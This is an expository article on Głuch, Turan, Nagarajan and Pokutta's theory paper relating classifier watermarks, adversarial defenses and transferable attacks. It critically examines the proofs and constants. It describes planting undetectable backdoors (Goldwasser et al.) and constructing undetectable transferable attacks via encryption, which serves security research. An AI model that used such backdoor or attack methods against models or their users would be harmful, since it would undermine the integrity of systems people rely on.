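# "The Good, the Bad and the Ugly" by Głuch, Turan, Nagarajan and Pokutta: watermarks, adversarial defenses and transferable attacks

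## The question and the three games

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2025), by Grzegorz Głuch, Berkant Turan, Sai Ganesh Nagarajan and Sebastian Pokutta, is a theory paper about the security of classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples to label inputs (marking an email "spam" or "not spam", for instance). It studies a conflict between two things a classifier's owner might want. Training a good classifier takes data, expertise and computing time, while copying it takes almost none of these. The owner may therefore want to plant hidden errors in the model, because a rival product that later makes the same odd mistakes is evidence of theft. But the owner's security team would like a model without errors that an outsider can exploit, or at least an alarm when someone tries.

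The two camps' goals seem incompatible. A thief can use the security team's methods too, so a method that disarms every exploitable error would also disarm the planted ones. If the planted errors survive everything a thief can try, the model has weaknesses that nobody can repair. Głuch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification problem admits a watermark, a defense, or an attack that works on all models at once. Because of the third possibility, the result does not guarantee that one of the two camps wins. The larger aim, according to Turan's project page *Watermarks, Adversarial Defenses & Transferable Attacks*, is to find out when an AI system can be secured and when it fundamentally cannot.

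### What backdoors had already shown

A backdoor is a hidden behavior in a model that only special inputs trigger. Backdoors were mostly known as a security problem in 2018, when Adi, Baum and colleagues used one to prove ownership of a model in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*. They picked 100 abstract images, gave each a random label, and trained an image classifier on these together with its normal data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the marked model labeled 93.81% of the test photographs correctly, against 93.42% for an unmarked one. It also returned the planted label on all 100 abstract images, while the unmarked model matched 7, roughly what chance would give. Further training did not easily remove a mark that had been there from the start. A mark added to a finished model was more fragile, and on the harder CIFAR-100 set one kind of retraining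 destroyed much of it.

Four years later, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a dishonest company that trains models for clients. They proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such a company can deliver a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained one. Anyone with a secret key can still change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input very slightly. This would be a problem for defenders even if they had a perfect training method, one whose models nobody can fool with small changes. If a backdoor of this kind exists for that method, then there is also a model that no efficient test can distinguish from the method's output, but that the key holder can fool on any input.

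A user can sometimes neutralize a backdoor without finding it, though. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyzed smoothing, in which the user adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. This works if the user knows a limit on how far the key holder will alter the input. But a key holder who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger alteration, and adding more noise eventually ruins the model's ordinary answers too. Smoothing therefore neutralizes some of these backdoors but does not guarantee immunity. How well it works against them in practice is still unclear. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version of one of the 2022 constructions but does not test smoothing on it.

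Some planted errors escape every efficient inspection, but a defender can still remove some of them. To ask for which problems the planter wins and for which the defender wins, we first need definitions that place both in a common setting.

### Tasks, errors and budgets

A learning task consists of a distribution D, which determines how often each input appears, and a rule h, which gives each input its correct label. For a spam filter, D describes how often each message arrives, and h labels it correctly as spam or not spam. The players don't know D or h and can only draw samples, which are inputs from D with their correct labels. Formally, an input is a string of n bits and a label is a single bit.

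In the final version of the paper, the pair (D, h) is drawn at random at the start, and the players must handle whichever pair comes up. If the pair were fixed in advance, someone could design a player with the right answers built in, which would not have to learn anything. The random draw prevents this. *Unified Taxonomy in AI Safety*, a 2024 poster by Głuch, Nagarajan and Turan, kept the pair fixed and excluded such players by separately requiring players to be "succinctly representable".

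The error of a classifier f is the share of inputs that it labels wrongly:

err(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ h(x)], with x drawn from D.

A filter that misclassifies one message in a hundred has error 0.01. ε stands for the error level that a good classifier must get down to. Most of the conditions below concern a batch of q queries instead of the whole distribution. For a batch, err(**x**, **y**) is the fraction of the answers **y** to the queries **x** that are wrong.

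The paper measures a player's computing power by circuit size, the number of logic gates the player may use. Any algorithm can be translated into a family of circuits, one for each input length, so this choice loses little generality. Limiting circuit size also limits data, because a circuit has to take in every sample it uses. For example, a circuit that reads 1,000 labeled messages of 10,000 bits each needs room for about ten million bits.

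Two sources of data are indistinguishable for a given size if no circuit up to that size can tell them apart much better than by guessing. If a circuit that receives one batch outputs 0 on 52% of batches from one source and on 49% of batches from the other, its advantage is three percentage points. Indistinguishability limits this advantage for all circuits of the allowed size, but the sources can still be very different. For example, a good pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string. Most strings of that length can never occur as its output, yet small circuits cannot distinguish the output from true coin flips. The attack in the paper depends on this gap between how much two sources differ and how much of the difference small circuits can detect.

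In classical learning theory, the VC dimension of a class of labeling rules is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "every number above t is positive", moving t can give a single point either label, but no t makes the smaller of two points positive and the larger negative, so the VC dimension is 1. Rules of the form "positive inside an interval, negative outside" can label two points in all four ways but cannot make the outer two of three points positive and the middle one negative, so their VC dimension is 2. When the VC dimension is small, a modest number of samples is enough to learn any rule in the class, whatever the distribution. Modern neural networks often learn well where this theory gives no useful guarantee, which is one reason the games below refer to a particular task rather than a class of rules.

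### Who moves, and what counts as success

All three games have the same two players. Alice sends the test queries, and Bob answers or flags them. The games differ in who trains the classifier and who is the adversary.

In the watermark game, Alice is the model's owner and Bob is the thief. Alice draws samples, trains f, prepares a batch **x** of q queries, and gives Bob both f and **x**. Bob may fine-tune f, smooth it, compare it with his own samples, or do any other computation that fits in his circuit before sending back answers **y**. If he gets too many wrong, Alice has her evidence. Adi and colleagues had defined watermark removal as a game in which the thief must produce a whole model that is as accurate as the original and fails the ownership check. Here Bob only has to answer q queries well. This is less work for Bob, so the requirement on Alice is stricter.

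In the adversarial defense game, Bob trains f and gives it to Alice, who is now the attacker and can study f before choosing her batch **x**. Bob replies with a bit b, which is 1 if he flags the batch as an attack and 0 if he lets it pass.

In a transferable attack, Alice is again the attacker. She draws samples and sends Bob a batch of queries **x**. Bob trains any model he likes, before or after seeing the queries, and returns answers **y**. Neither player sends the other a model. On their poster, Głuch and colleagues describe this as "a way to undetectably attack all models".

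The conditions hold only with certain probabilities: l for learning a good f, c for events that should happen, and s for events that should not, where s is smaller than c. S_A and S_B are the sizes of Alice's and Bob's circuits.

| Game | Condition | Requirement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Correctness | Alice's f has error at most ε | at least l |
| Watermark | Uniqueness | Some Bob of size S_A, training from scratch, errs on at most 2ε of the queries | at least c |
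| Watermark | Unremovability | Every Bob of size up to S_B errs on more than 2ε of the queries | each such Bob escapes with probability at most s |
| Watermark | Undetectability | No Bob of size up to S_B can tell the queries from q ordinary inputs, even with f in hand | advantage at most s/2 |
| Defense | Correctness | Bob's f has error at most ε | at least l |
| Defense | Completeness | Bob lets a batch of q ordinary inputs pass (b = 0) | at least c |
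| Defense | Soundness | No Alice of size up to S_A makes f err on more than 7ε of her queries without a flag | each such Alice succeeds with probability at most s |
| Transferable attack | Transferability | Every Bob of size up to S_B errs on more than 2ε of the queries | at least c |
| Transferable attack | Undetectability | No Bob of size up to S_B can tell the queries from q ordinary inputs | advantage at most s/2 |

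The factor 2 allows for chance variation. If ε is 1% and a batch has 1,000 queries, an honest model with error ε will get about 10 wrong, sometimes a few more. By a standard bound, the chance of more than 20 errors is below 4%, so a batch that causes more than 20 is probably not ordinary data. The 7 in the soundness condition is there only to make the proof of the main theorem work. It leaves a gap in which Bob is free to flag the batch or not, when f gets between 20 and 70 of Alice's 1,000 queries wrong.

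Uniqueness protects people who trained their own models from false accusations. Without it, Alice could send questions that are too hard for anyone and accuse everyone who fails of theft. Together with unremovability, it also limits what any watermark can do. If Bob, the thief, had as large a circuit as Alice, he could discard the stolen model and train his own. By uniqueness, he would then pass the test with probability at least c, which is more than the s that unremovability allows him. So S_B has to be smaller than S_A, and a watermark can only catch thieves who use less computation than the owner did. That restriction seems fair, since a thief who can train his own model has no need to steal one.

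The definition differs most from 2018 practice in requiring undetectability. Abstract images used as triggers do not look like ordinary inputs, such as photographs of trucks, so a thief who sees a hundred of them can guess that he is being tested and refuse to answer or answer at random. In the game, Alice has to find triggers that pass for ordinary inputs.

In all three games, the correct rule h determines what counts as an error, but neither player has access to it. This is deliberate, because a player with access to h could answer every query correctly and the games would become trivial. As a result, the definitions alone give Alice no general procedure for grading Bob's answers in a real dispute.

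### A defense that may give up, and an attack with no target

In most work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err, a model is robust if it still gives the right answer. If someone puts a sticker on a stop sign, the model should still read "stop". The defense here is more modest, because Bob only has to notice that something is wrong. Once he sets b = 1, his labels don't have to be correct. That is enough for many uses, since a service that knows it is under attack can refuse the requests or call in a person. Completeness prevents Bob from flagging everything.

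In exchange, the guarantee covers much more. Smoothing and most research on robustness require a limit on how much an input is altered. In this game, Alice can send any inputs, including ones that resemble no real data, and she chooses them with full knowledge of f.

The drawback is that the alarm is coarse. Bob gives one bit for the whole batch, so he need not know which queries are bad, and some wrong answers can go undetected if there are too few to reach the threshold. In the example with a thousand queries, Alice may get away with 70 errors. That is tolerable for a spam filter, but a defense that is sound in this sense would offer little reassurance where a single wrong answer can kill someone.

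The transferable attack, by contrast, is unusually demanding. Researchers have known for years that an adversarial example computed against one model often fools others, and the 2024 workshop abstract of *Unified Taxonomy in AI Safety* cites such attacks on neural-network classifiers and large language models. Those attacks start from a model, and researchers test by experiment whether they transfer to others. In this game, Alice has no model to start from. She must commit to her method first, and her queries must then defeat every Bob within the size limit, including one designed with full knowledge of her method and trained with access to her queries.

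Alice's batch can make Bob err more often than usual even though it looks to him like ordinary data, on which he can learn a classifier with error ε. This is possible because the batch can be full of hard cases that he can't recognize as hard. He has no correct labels for the queries, so he can't count his mistakes. If he could, the unusual failure rate would let him tell her batch from ordinary data, which undetectability forbids. A transferable attack therefore requires a task in which Bob can't tell which inputs are hard. "The Good, the Bad and the Ugly" constructs one with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it.

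### From poster to NeurIPS

Głuch, Nagarajan and Turan first presented the three games at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. On their poster, the players are a verifier and a prover, with limits on running time instead of circuit size. The poster already includes the thresholds 2ε and 7ε and the claim that every learning task has at least one of the three schemes. Pokutta joined as an author for the text posted on arXiv in October 2024, which had the present title. In 2025 the four presented *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* at the 1st Workshop on GenAI Watermarking, held alongside the conference ICLR. Despite the workshop's name, the watermarks in the paper identify stolen classifiers, not generated text or images. By then the abstract of the workshop version also included the result that any transferable attack yields a cryptographic tool.

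The paper then appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025 with the subtitle "Meta-Analysis of Watermarks, Transferable Attacks and Adversarial Defenses". It is not a meta-analysis in the statistical sense and contains no experiments. Głuch and colleagues posted a revised text on arXiv on 21 January 2026.

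## The main theorem and its proof

The main theorem of Głuch and colleagues concerns tasks that a fairly small circuit can learn. Fix a size S, and let m stand for a size of order √S/log S, a little below the square root of S. Suppose a circuit of size m can learn the task to error ε with probability at least 47/48. Then at every input length at least one of three things exists:

- a watermark of size S that holds against thieves of size about m,
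- a defense of size O(S), meaning at most a constant times S, that holds against attackers of size about m, or
- a transferable attack of size S that works on every Bob of size S.

The formal version attaches a probability to each property.

| Outcome | Guaranteed probabilities |
|---|---|
| Watermark | Alice's model is good: at least 10/24. An independently trained model passes her test: at least 21/24. A thief passes: at most 19/24. |
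| Defense | Bob's model is good: at least 47/48. An ordinary batch raises no alarm: at least 13/24. An attack succeeds without an alarm: at most 11/24. |
| Transferable attack | Bob errs on more than 2ε of the queries: at least 3/24. A distinguisher's advantage: at most 19/48. |

### A game between a watermarker and a thief

A thief who evades a watermark has either answered the trigger queries correctly or recognized them as a test. A defender needs the same two abilities, so any good method of removing watermarks is also a candidate defense. The proof formalizes this as a single game in which Alice tries to build a watermark and Bob tries to remove it.

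Alice picks a circuit of size m that outputs a classifier f and a batch of queries **x**. Bob picks a circuit of size m that takes f and a batch, and outputs answers **y** and a flag b. Half the time Bob gets Alice's batch, and half the time he gets q ordinary inputs. On Alice's batch he wins if he errs on at most 2ε of the queries or raises the flag. On ordinary inputs he wins only if he errs on at most 2ε of them and leaves the flag down. He also wins whenever f has error above ε, because Alice has then failed to produce a good model. His payoff is his overall chance of winning:

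½ · Pr[err(f) > ε, or err(**x**, **y**) ≤ 2ε, or b = 1], with **x** from Alice,
\+ ½ · Pr[err(f) > ε, or (err(**x**, **y**) ≤ 2ε and b = 0)], with **x** ordinary.

Bob can always get ½ by flagging everything. If Alice's queries look exactly like ordinary inputs and no Bob can answer them, he can't do better than that. If she sends only ordinary inputs along with a good f, a Bob who answers with f and never flags wins almost every time. So a payoff near ½ means Alice has good triggers, and a payoff near 1 means Bob can cope with whatever she sends.

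The game is zero-sum, since Alice wants the payoff low and Bob wants it high. Each may use a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over circuits. By von Neumann's min-max theorem, the game has a value v such that Alice has a mixed strategy that keeps the expected payoff at most v whatever Bob plays, and Bob has one that keeps it at least v whatever Alice plays. These two strategies form an equilibrium. The proof splits into two cases, depending on whether v is at least 19/24.

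### Why the gap is roughly quadratic

An optimal mixed strategy may assign positive probability to every circuit of size m. In this model each gate is an AND, OR or NOT with at most m choices for each of its two inputs, so there are at most (3m²)^m circuits. For m = 1,000 this bound is about 10^6,477, and no player of size S could implement a mixed strategy over that many circuits.

Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved in 1994 that a player loses little by replacing an optimal mixed strategy with a uniform choice from a short list. To show that such a list exists for Alice, one draws k circuits at random from her optimal mixed strategy. Against any one of Bob's circuits, the average payoff over the list exceeds the value by η or more with probability at most e^(−2kη²). If Bob has c circuits and k is larger than ln(c)/(2η²),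 the expected number of his circuits that exceed the value by this much is below one, so for some list none of them does. The same argument gives Bob a list.

In the game above, ln(c) is of order m log m, so each player needs a list of about m log m circuits of size m. A single circuit with about m² log² m gates can hold the whole list and a switch that picks an entry at random. Setting this gate count equal to S gives m of order √S/log S. The gap in the theorem arises because the players in the game have size m, but the strategies that the proof extracts have size about m².

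The gap was far wider in the first version, which ruled out built-in answers by requiring every circuit to have a short description, of length about 100 times the logarithm of its size. Few circuits have one, so the lists are short too. But each list is later used as a player, and then it also needs a short description. The number of entries in a list and the length of each entry's description both grow as log m, so the total length grows as (log m)^2. Because this had to fit within log T, where T is the stronger side's running time, the weaker side got only T^(1/√log T) steps. The final version doesn't need short descriptions because it draws the task at random.

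With base-2 logarithms and T = 2^100, the first bound allows the weaker side 2^10 steps, or about 1,000. With S = 2^100, the final bound allows about 10^13 gates. Both figures ignore constants. These matter a great deal in the first version, because its formal theorem divides the exponent by a further 2^20, about a million, which Głuch and colleagues left out on their 2024 poster. With that factor, the weaker side gets only about one step at T = 2^100, and T would need some 33 trillion digits to allow it 1,000 steps. The final version doesn't give a value for its constant, so 10^13 is only a rough guide.

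### A high value gives a defense

Suppose the payoff at equilibrium is at least 19/24. Bob trains f with the small learner, sends it to Alice and receives her batch. He then runs his equilibrium strategy on f and the batch to get answers **y** and a flag b. He raises the alarm if b = 1, or if **y** and f disagree on more than a 3ε fraction of the queries.

To prove soundness, suppose some attacker could, with probability above 11/24, make f err on more than 7ε of the queries without raising an alarm. Whenever that happens, **y** agrees with f on all but 3ε of the queries, so **y** is wrong on more than 4ε of them and Bob loses the game. Now let Alice train f with the same learner and then run this attacker. Bob wins on her batches less than 13/24 of the time, apart from the 1/48 chance that the learner fails. Even if he wins on every ordinary batch, his payoff is below 1/48 + 13/48 + 24/48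 = 19/24, which is a contradiction because his equilibrium strategy must earn at least 19/24. The proof of completeness uses the same sum, with an Alice who sends only ordinary inputs.

The completeness argument has two flaws as printed, and both look fixable. It treats the defense's alarm as Bob's flag in the game, although the alarm can also go off because **y** and f disagree. Suppose ε = 1% and a batch has 1,000 ordinary inputs. Bob can get 20 wrong and still win, and f may get 11 wrong with slightly bad luck. If these errors fall on different inputs, the two disagree on 31, which is over the limit of 3ε (30 inputs), so Bob raises a false alarm. Raising the limit to 4ε fixes this for long batches. Soundness holds, because **y** would still be wrong on more than 3ε of the queries in a successful attack.

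The other flaw is in the approximation. Lipton and Young's theorem gives strategies that are only within η of optimal, and the final version takes η = 1/32 but leaves no margin for this error. An error of 1/32 in the payoff can lower completeness to 23/48 and raise the attacker's success rate to 25/48, which is worse than a random alarm would do. The first version took η = 1/256 and had enough margin for the error. Going back to a smaller η would lengthen the lists by only a constant factor.

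### A low value gives a watermark or an attack

If Bob's payoff at equilibrium is below 19/24, Alice's equilibrium strategy is the natural candidate for a watermark, since no Bob can do better against it. Let p be the probability that her f is good. A Bob who answers with f and flips a coin for his flag wins every time f is bad and about half the time when it is good, so his payoff is about 1 − p/2. This must be below 19/24, so p must exceed 10/24, the figure in the theorem.

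A similar argument gives undetectability. If Bob answers with f and uses a distinguisher's guess as his flag, his payoff is approximately the probability that the guess is right. So no distinguisher in the game can be right more than 19/24 of the time. This is a weak guarantee, because 19/24 is well above the 1/2 that random guessing achieves.

Unremovability doesn't follow from the low value alone, because the payoff averages over Alice's batches and ordinary ones. If f is wrong on every trigger, a thief who always returns the opposite of f's answer passes Alice's test perfectly. He gets nearly all ordinary inputs wrong, so his payoff is only about ½, and the low value doesn't rule him out. Alice can stop him by sending her triggers half the time and an ordinary batch the other half. A thief of size m then passes with probability at most the payoff he would get in the game by never flagging.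 The mixture also helps with undetectability, because it halves a distinguisher's advantage. A distinguisher that is right 19/24 of the time can have an advantage of 14/24, which is more than the 19/48 that the theorem allows, and the mixture reduces it to 7/24.

Whether Alice has a watermark or a transferable attack now depends on uniqueness. If some Bob of size S can train his own model and, with probability at least 21/24, answer her queries with an error rate of at most 2ε, then uniqueness holds and she has a watermark. Otherwise, every Bob of size S has an error rate above 2ε with probability more than 3/24, so her queries alone, without f, are a transferable attack.

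The proof seems to have a gap. Transferability holds against Bobs of size S, because uniqueness concerns circuits of that size. But the argument for undetectability turns a distinguisher into a Bob who plays the game, and the game only allows Bobs of size m. This doesn't rule out a larger distinguisher, although the theorem states undetectability against size S. On this reading, the proof gives an attack that makes every Bob of size S err but is only guaranteed to go undetected by circuits of size about √S/log S. A Bob of size S might recognize the bad batches every time. For S = 2^100, the proof gives undetectability against circuits of about 10^13 gates, while the theorem states it for about 10^30.

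This matters because a circuit can much more easily fool circuits smaller than itself. By Lipton and Young's sampling argument, a list of about m log m random strings can be indistinguishable from true randomness for every circuit of size m. A circuit of size S can store such a list if the strings aren't too long, so no cryptography is needed. Głuch and colleagues have not described this point as an error, and the paper's NeurIPS record showed no erratum in August 2026. The revised text still limits both players in the game to the smaller size.

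### How much the constants promise

Even without these gaps, the guarantees in the theorem are weak. An innocent model may fail the watermark test 12.5% of the time, and a thief may fail it as little as 21% of the time, so a single failed test is little evidence of theft. The defense guarantee isn't much better than chance. A Bob who ignores the batch and raises the alarm with probability 11/24 would satisfy completeness and miss 13/24 of attacks, while the theorem only guarantees a miss rate of at most 11/24.

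The theorem's constants for a transferable attack are loose enough to admit cases that should hardly count as one. Suppose that every ordinary input begins with 0, and that the correct rule gives random labels to inputs that begin with 1. Alice sends a batch of ordinary inputs with probability 5/6 and a batch of inputs that begin with 1 with probability 1/6. Bob can't learn the random labels, so he gets about half of them wrong. His error is therefore too high about one time in six, which is more than the required 3/24. No distinguisher can have an advantage above 1/6, which is below the limit of 19/48. This meets the theorem's conditions for a transferable attack, even though Bob can detect every bad batch by checking the first bit of an input.

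Flagging any batch that contains an input beginning with 1 is an easy defense for the same task. The first version's claim that a task with a transferable attack has neither a watermark nor a defense is false with these constants, though it may be true of attacks that nearly always succeed. The attack that Głuch and colleagues build from encryption is much stronger than the theorem requires, so the weak constants come from the general proof and don't limit what an attack can achieve.

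In the formal theorem, one of the three schemes exists "with frequency 1/3". The proof treats each input length separately and finds at least one scheme for each, but the scheme may differ between lengths, for example a watermark for inputs of 100 bits and a defense for inputs of 101. Since there are only three schemes, at least one of them must exist for at least a third of all lengths. For someone who works with inputs of a fixed size, it is more useful to know that at least one scheme exists for every length.

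### From existence to a working defense

Głuch and colleagues draw a rule of thumb from the sizes, which is that defending against an attacker with computing power T takes about T². The logarithms raise this considerably. Against an attacker with a million gates, T² is 10^12, but solving √S/log S = 10^6 gives an S of about 2.6 × 10^15, before any constants. The rule also applies only to tasks for which the game comes out in Bob's favor. On other tasks, the theorem doesn't guarantee a defense of any size. The theorem also doesn't show that a defender must need this much computing power, since the square comes from storing a long list of circuits and a particular task may allow a smaller defense.

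A defender with enough computing power would still have to find the defense. The proof shows that a suitable list of circuits exists but doesn't identify them, and the list may be different for every input length. Lipton and Young show that, given a way to look up any payoff, finding near-optimal strategies is in the complexity class Σ₂^P. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some object passes every one of an exponentially large set of checks, and researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve the hardest of them. Simple greedy methods can find the short lists, but they need the full table of payoffs, which for m = 1,000 could have 10^6,477 rows.

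As a practical substitute, Głuch and colleagues suggest replacing the circuits with neural networks and using iterative algorithms developed for very large games. These algorithms start with a few strategies for each player, solve the game restricted to those strategies, look for a new strategy that does well against the current solution, add it and repeat. Głuch and colleagues hope that such a procedure could determine which of the three schemes a task admits and produce a working version of it.

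That experiment would be useful, but it couldn't settle the question as the theorem does. A Bob who beats every Alice found in training may still lose to one that training missed, so a high score would not certify a defense. The experimenter would also need correct labels for whatever queries Alice invents in order to compute the payoff. These are easy to get for a synthetic task with a known rule, but for a spam filter someone would have to read and label the messages.

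## A task with a transferable attack, built from encryption

The main theorem allows for transferable attacks but doesn't show that any exist. Every learnable task might still have a watermark or a defense, which would make the third option unnecessary. Głuch and colleagues therefore use fully homomorphic encryption to build a task that has a transferable attack.

### Computing on data that nobody can read

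Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos proposed this kind of encryption in 1978, and Gentry found the first working scheme in 2009. A scheme has four operations:

- KeyGen produces a public key, which everyone may see, and a secret key.
- Enc uses the public key and some fresh random bits to turn a message bit into a ciphertext. The same bit therefore has many different ciphertexts.
- Dec uses the secret key to recover the bit.
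- Eval takes the public key, a circuit C and the ciphertexts of an input x, and returns a ciphertext of C(x).

With Eval, a company could run its spam filter on an encrypted email and return an encrypted verdict, without learning the contents of either. The definition also limits the length of Eval's output, whatever the size of C. Otherwise Eval could attach C to the ciphertext, and Dec would have to run C after decrypting.

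The scheme guarantees that no efficient algorithm with the public key can tell an encryption of 0 from an encryption of 1, except with a negligible advantage. "Negligible" means that the advantage eventually falls below every inverse polynomial as the keys get longer. Enc needs random bits because if each bit had only one ciphertext, anyone could encrypt 0 and 1 with the public key and see which result matched a given ciphertext. The guarantee extends to longer messages, so an encrypted point on a circle looks like any other encrypted point.

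### Points on a circle

The construction starts with a task that uses no encryption. The inputs are points on a circle, and a line through the center, at an unknown angle, separates the positive points from the negative ones. A learner who has seen K random labeled points knows only that the line passes somewhere between the nearest positive and negative points. That gap shrinks in proportion to 1/K, so reaching error ε takes about 1/ε samples, and reaching error ε² takes about 1/ε².

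Głuch and colleagues then encrypt each sample with probability ½, both the point and its label, and leave the rest open. Any encryption of the correct label counts as a correct answer to an encrypted point. A learner can do well on both kinds of sample by finding the line from the open samples and using Eval to apply it to the encrypted points.

The labels of encrypted points have to be encrypted too. If they were plain, a classifier that predicted them correctly would reveal on which side of the line an encrypted point lies, and the security guarantee rules this out. No efficient learner could then do much better than guessing on the encrypted half of the data.

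### How Alice beats a better-informed Bob

Alice draws about 1/ε samples and uses the open ones to locate the line to within about ε. For each query she flips a coin. On heads she sends a random open point. On tails she picks a random point within about ε of her estimated boundary, encrypts it and sends the ciphertext.

Bob may use up to about 1/ε² samples, so he can know the line much better than Alice does, but in the paper's sketch his error is still at least about 10ε². His mistakes lie close to the line, which is where Alice's encrypted points come from. Her arc contains only about an ε share of the circle, so an overall error of 10ε² becomes an error of 10ε²/ε = 10ε within it. He makes very few mistakes on the open queries, which are half of the batch, so he errs on about 5ε of all queries, above the limit of 2ε. If ε is 1%, Bob gets 0.1% of ordinary inputs wrong but 5% of Alice's.

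Bob can't detect the attack because the batch has the usual mix of open and encrypted points, the open ones are ordinary, and he can't read the encrypted ones. He could use Eval to test whether an encrypted point lies near the line, but the result would also be encrypted.

The attack needs both encrypted and unencrypted samples. If all samples were encrypted, Alice could still learn a good classifier by running a learning algorithm under Eval, but her estimate of the line would also be encrypted, so she wouldn't know which points to pick. If all samples were unencrypted, Bob would see that her queries cluster near the line.

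### The sizes in the formal version

In the formal theorem, Alice has size 10³/ε^1.3 and sends 16/ε queries, and the attack works on every Bob of size up to 1/(100ε²). It succeeds with probability at least 9/10, and a distinguisher's advantage is negligible. Bob's size limit grows faster than Alice's size as ε shrinks, but its constant is much smaller, so Alice is the smaller party only if ε^0.7 is below 10⁻⁵, or ε below about 7 × 10⁻⁸. At ε = 10⁻⁸, she has about 2.5 × 10¹³ gates and he has up to 10¹⁴. She sends 1.6 billion queries and succeeds if he gets more than 32 of them wrong.

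Even these figures understate the computation the attack needs. The exponent is 1.3 instead of 1 partly because Alice has to encrypt her points, and the proof allows about 1/ε^0.2 gates for each query. At ε = 10⁻⁸ that is 40 gates, far too few for any real encryption scheme. If one encryption takes a million gates, ε has to be 10⁻³⁰ or less, and Alice needs about 10⁴² gates. Nobody could run this attack as specified, and the theorem is only about what is possible in principle as sizes grow.

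The proof also contains a mistake that affects the constants. It relies on a lemma that a learner with K samples has at most a 3% chance of getting an error of 1/(2K) or less. Proving this requires a 97% chance that no sample falls close to the line, but the proof's own calculation gives only about 3%. The lemma is false, because a learner who guesses the middle of the gap gets an error that small about 63% of the time. The error does exceed 1/(66K) with probability 97%, so the scaling is unchanged, and the rest of the argument works if Bob's size is at most about 1/(2,000ε²). Alice is then the smaller party only when ε is below about 10⁻⁹.

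### Does classification need the third option?

The abstract of the first version calls the transferable attack a "necessary option". The circle task doesn't establish this for the main theorem because, as Głuch and colleagues point out, an encrypted point has many valid answers, one for each encryption of its label. The main theorem is about classification, where each input has only one correct label.

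The difference affects the proof because the defense in the main theorem compares two sets of answers and raises an alarm if they disagree too often. This makes sense in classification, where two correct answers are always the same. On the encrypted points, two correct answers are usually different strings, and Bob can't tell whether they encrypt the same label. He therefore can't check an answer, even though he can produce a good one. Głuch and colleagues say this gap between generating and verifying is why their proof doesn't carry over to generative tasks, such as writing text, where an input also has many good answers.

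The constants pose a smaller problem. A defense only has to raise an alarm when f errs on more than 7ε of the queries, but the attack causes an error rate of about 5ε in the sketch and about 3.5ε in the formal proof. As specified, the attack therefore doesn't break a defense with the same ε. Alice can fix this by choosing points closer to the line, since the formal proof already has her locate the line to within about ε/10.

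*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025), a follow-up by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, removes the main restriction. It constructs a true classification task with a transferable attack, using only ordinary public-key encryption, which has no Eval. It also shows how to turn any classification task into one with such an attack.

A simpler construction also meets the definitions. It uses a pseudorandom generator that stretches seeds of n/2 bits to strings of n bits. The ordinary inputs are the generator's outputs, all with label 0, and every other string has label 1. This task is trivial to learn, because a classifier that always answers 0 never errs on ordinary inputs. For each query, Alice flips a coin and sends either an ordinary input or n truly random bits. Almost none of the random strings are outputs of the generator, so almost all have label 1. Bob can't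 tell the two kinds of query apart, so he gets about half the queries wrong.

This task has no defense either. A good f outputs 0 on nearly all ordinary inputs, so it must also output 0 on nearly all random strings, or it would distinguish the two. An attacker who sends only random strings makes f err almost every time, and Bob can't flag them without flagging ordinary inputs too. The example is artificial in one respect: Bob errs only on strings that never occur in ordinary data. The circle task avoids this, since any of Alice's queries could occur in ordinary data, and the rule that labels them is the one Bob has learned.

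So a defense doesn't always exist, even for classification. It is less clear whether a watermark might exist instead. In the first version of the paper, Głuch and colleagues argued that a transferable attack rules out a watermark because the attack conflicts with uniqueness, the requirement that someone who trains an independent model can pass the test. The attack's queries do violate uniqueness, but Alice might have other queries that don't.

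Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss avoid the question by dropping the watermark from the list. They prove that when one side has quadratically more computing power, every learnable classification task has an attack or a defense. A watermark is a special case of an attack. If a thief can't answer the queries with the stolen model, he can't answer them without it, so the same queries defeat every Bob of the thief's size. On this account, the attack is the option that can't be dropped for classification. But under stronger cryptographic assumptions, the same paper describes a generative task that has neither an attack nor a defense when the gap in computing power is slightly less than quadratic.

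### From an attack back to cryptography

Głuch and colleagues also prove a converse, that a transferable attack yields a cryptographic object called an EFID pair. This is a pair of distributions that small circuits can sample and that are far apart in total variation distance, yet indistinguishable to circuits of a given size. Total variation distance is the largest advantage a distinguisher with unlimited computing power could have. Goldreich showed in 1990 that, under the standard definition, EFID pairs exist exactly when pseudorandom generators do.

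The two distributions are a batch of q ordinary inputs and a batch from Alice. Undetectability makes them indistinguishable to any Bob. The proof shows that they are far apart with a distinguisher that trains a classifier f, runs it on the batch, and counts the errors using the correct rule h. It outputs "ordinary" if the fraction of wrong answers is at most 2ε, and "Alice" otherwise. Let p be the probability that training succeeds. On ordinary batches the output is correct with probability at least p − e^(−εq/3), where e^(−εq/3) bounds the chance that an unlucky draw causes too many errors. On Alice's batches it is correct with probability at least c, provided that the learner is small enough to count as one of the Bobs she can fool. The theorem therefore assumes that Alice and the learner are no larger than Bob, which the circle task satisfies only at the tiny values of ε above. Undetectability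 still holds because Bob doesn't have h and so can't run this test.

The theorem states the resulting distance as at least

½(p + c − 1 − e^(−εq/3)).

The factor ½ is unnecessary, since the argument gives twice this distance. For the circle task, c is 9/10, p is close to 1 and the last term is about 0.005, so even the stated bound is almost 0.45. Any efficient Bob has only a negligible distinguishing advantage, so this is an EFID pair. This is unsurprising, because the task was built from encryption.

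For the attacks that the main theorem provides, p is 47/48 and c is 3/24. The stated distance is then at most about 0.05, or 0.10 without the factor ½, while the allowed advantage is 19/48, or about 0.40. With these constants the implication is trivial, because a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time meet all the requirements without any cryptography. They are at distance 0.1, so nobody can distinguish one toss of each with an advantage above 0.1.

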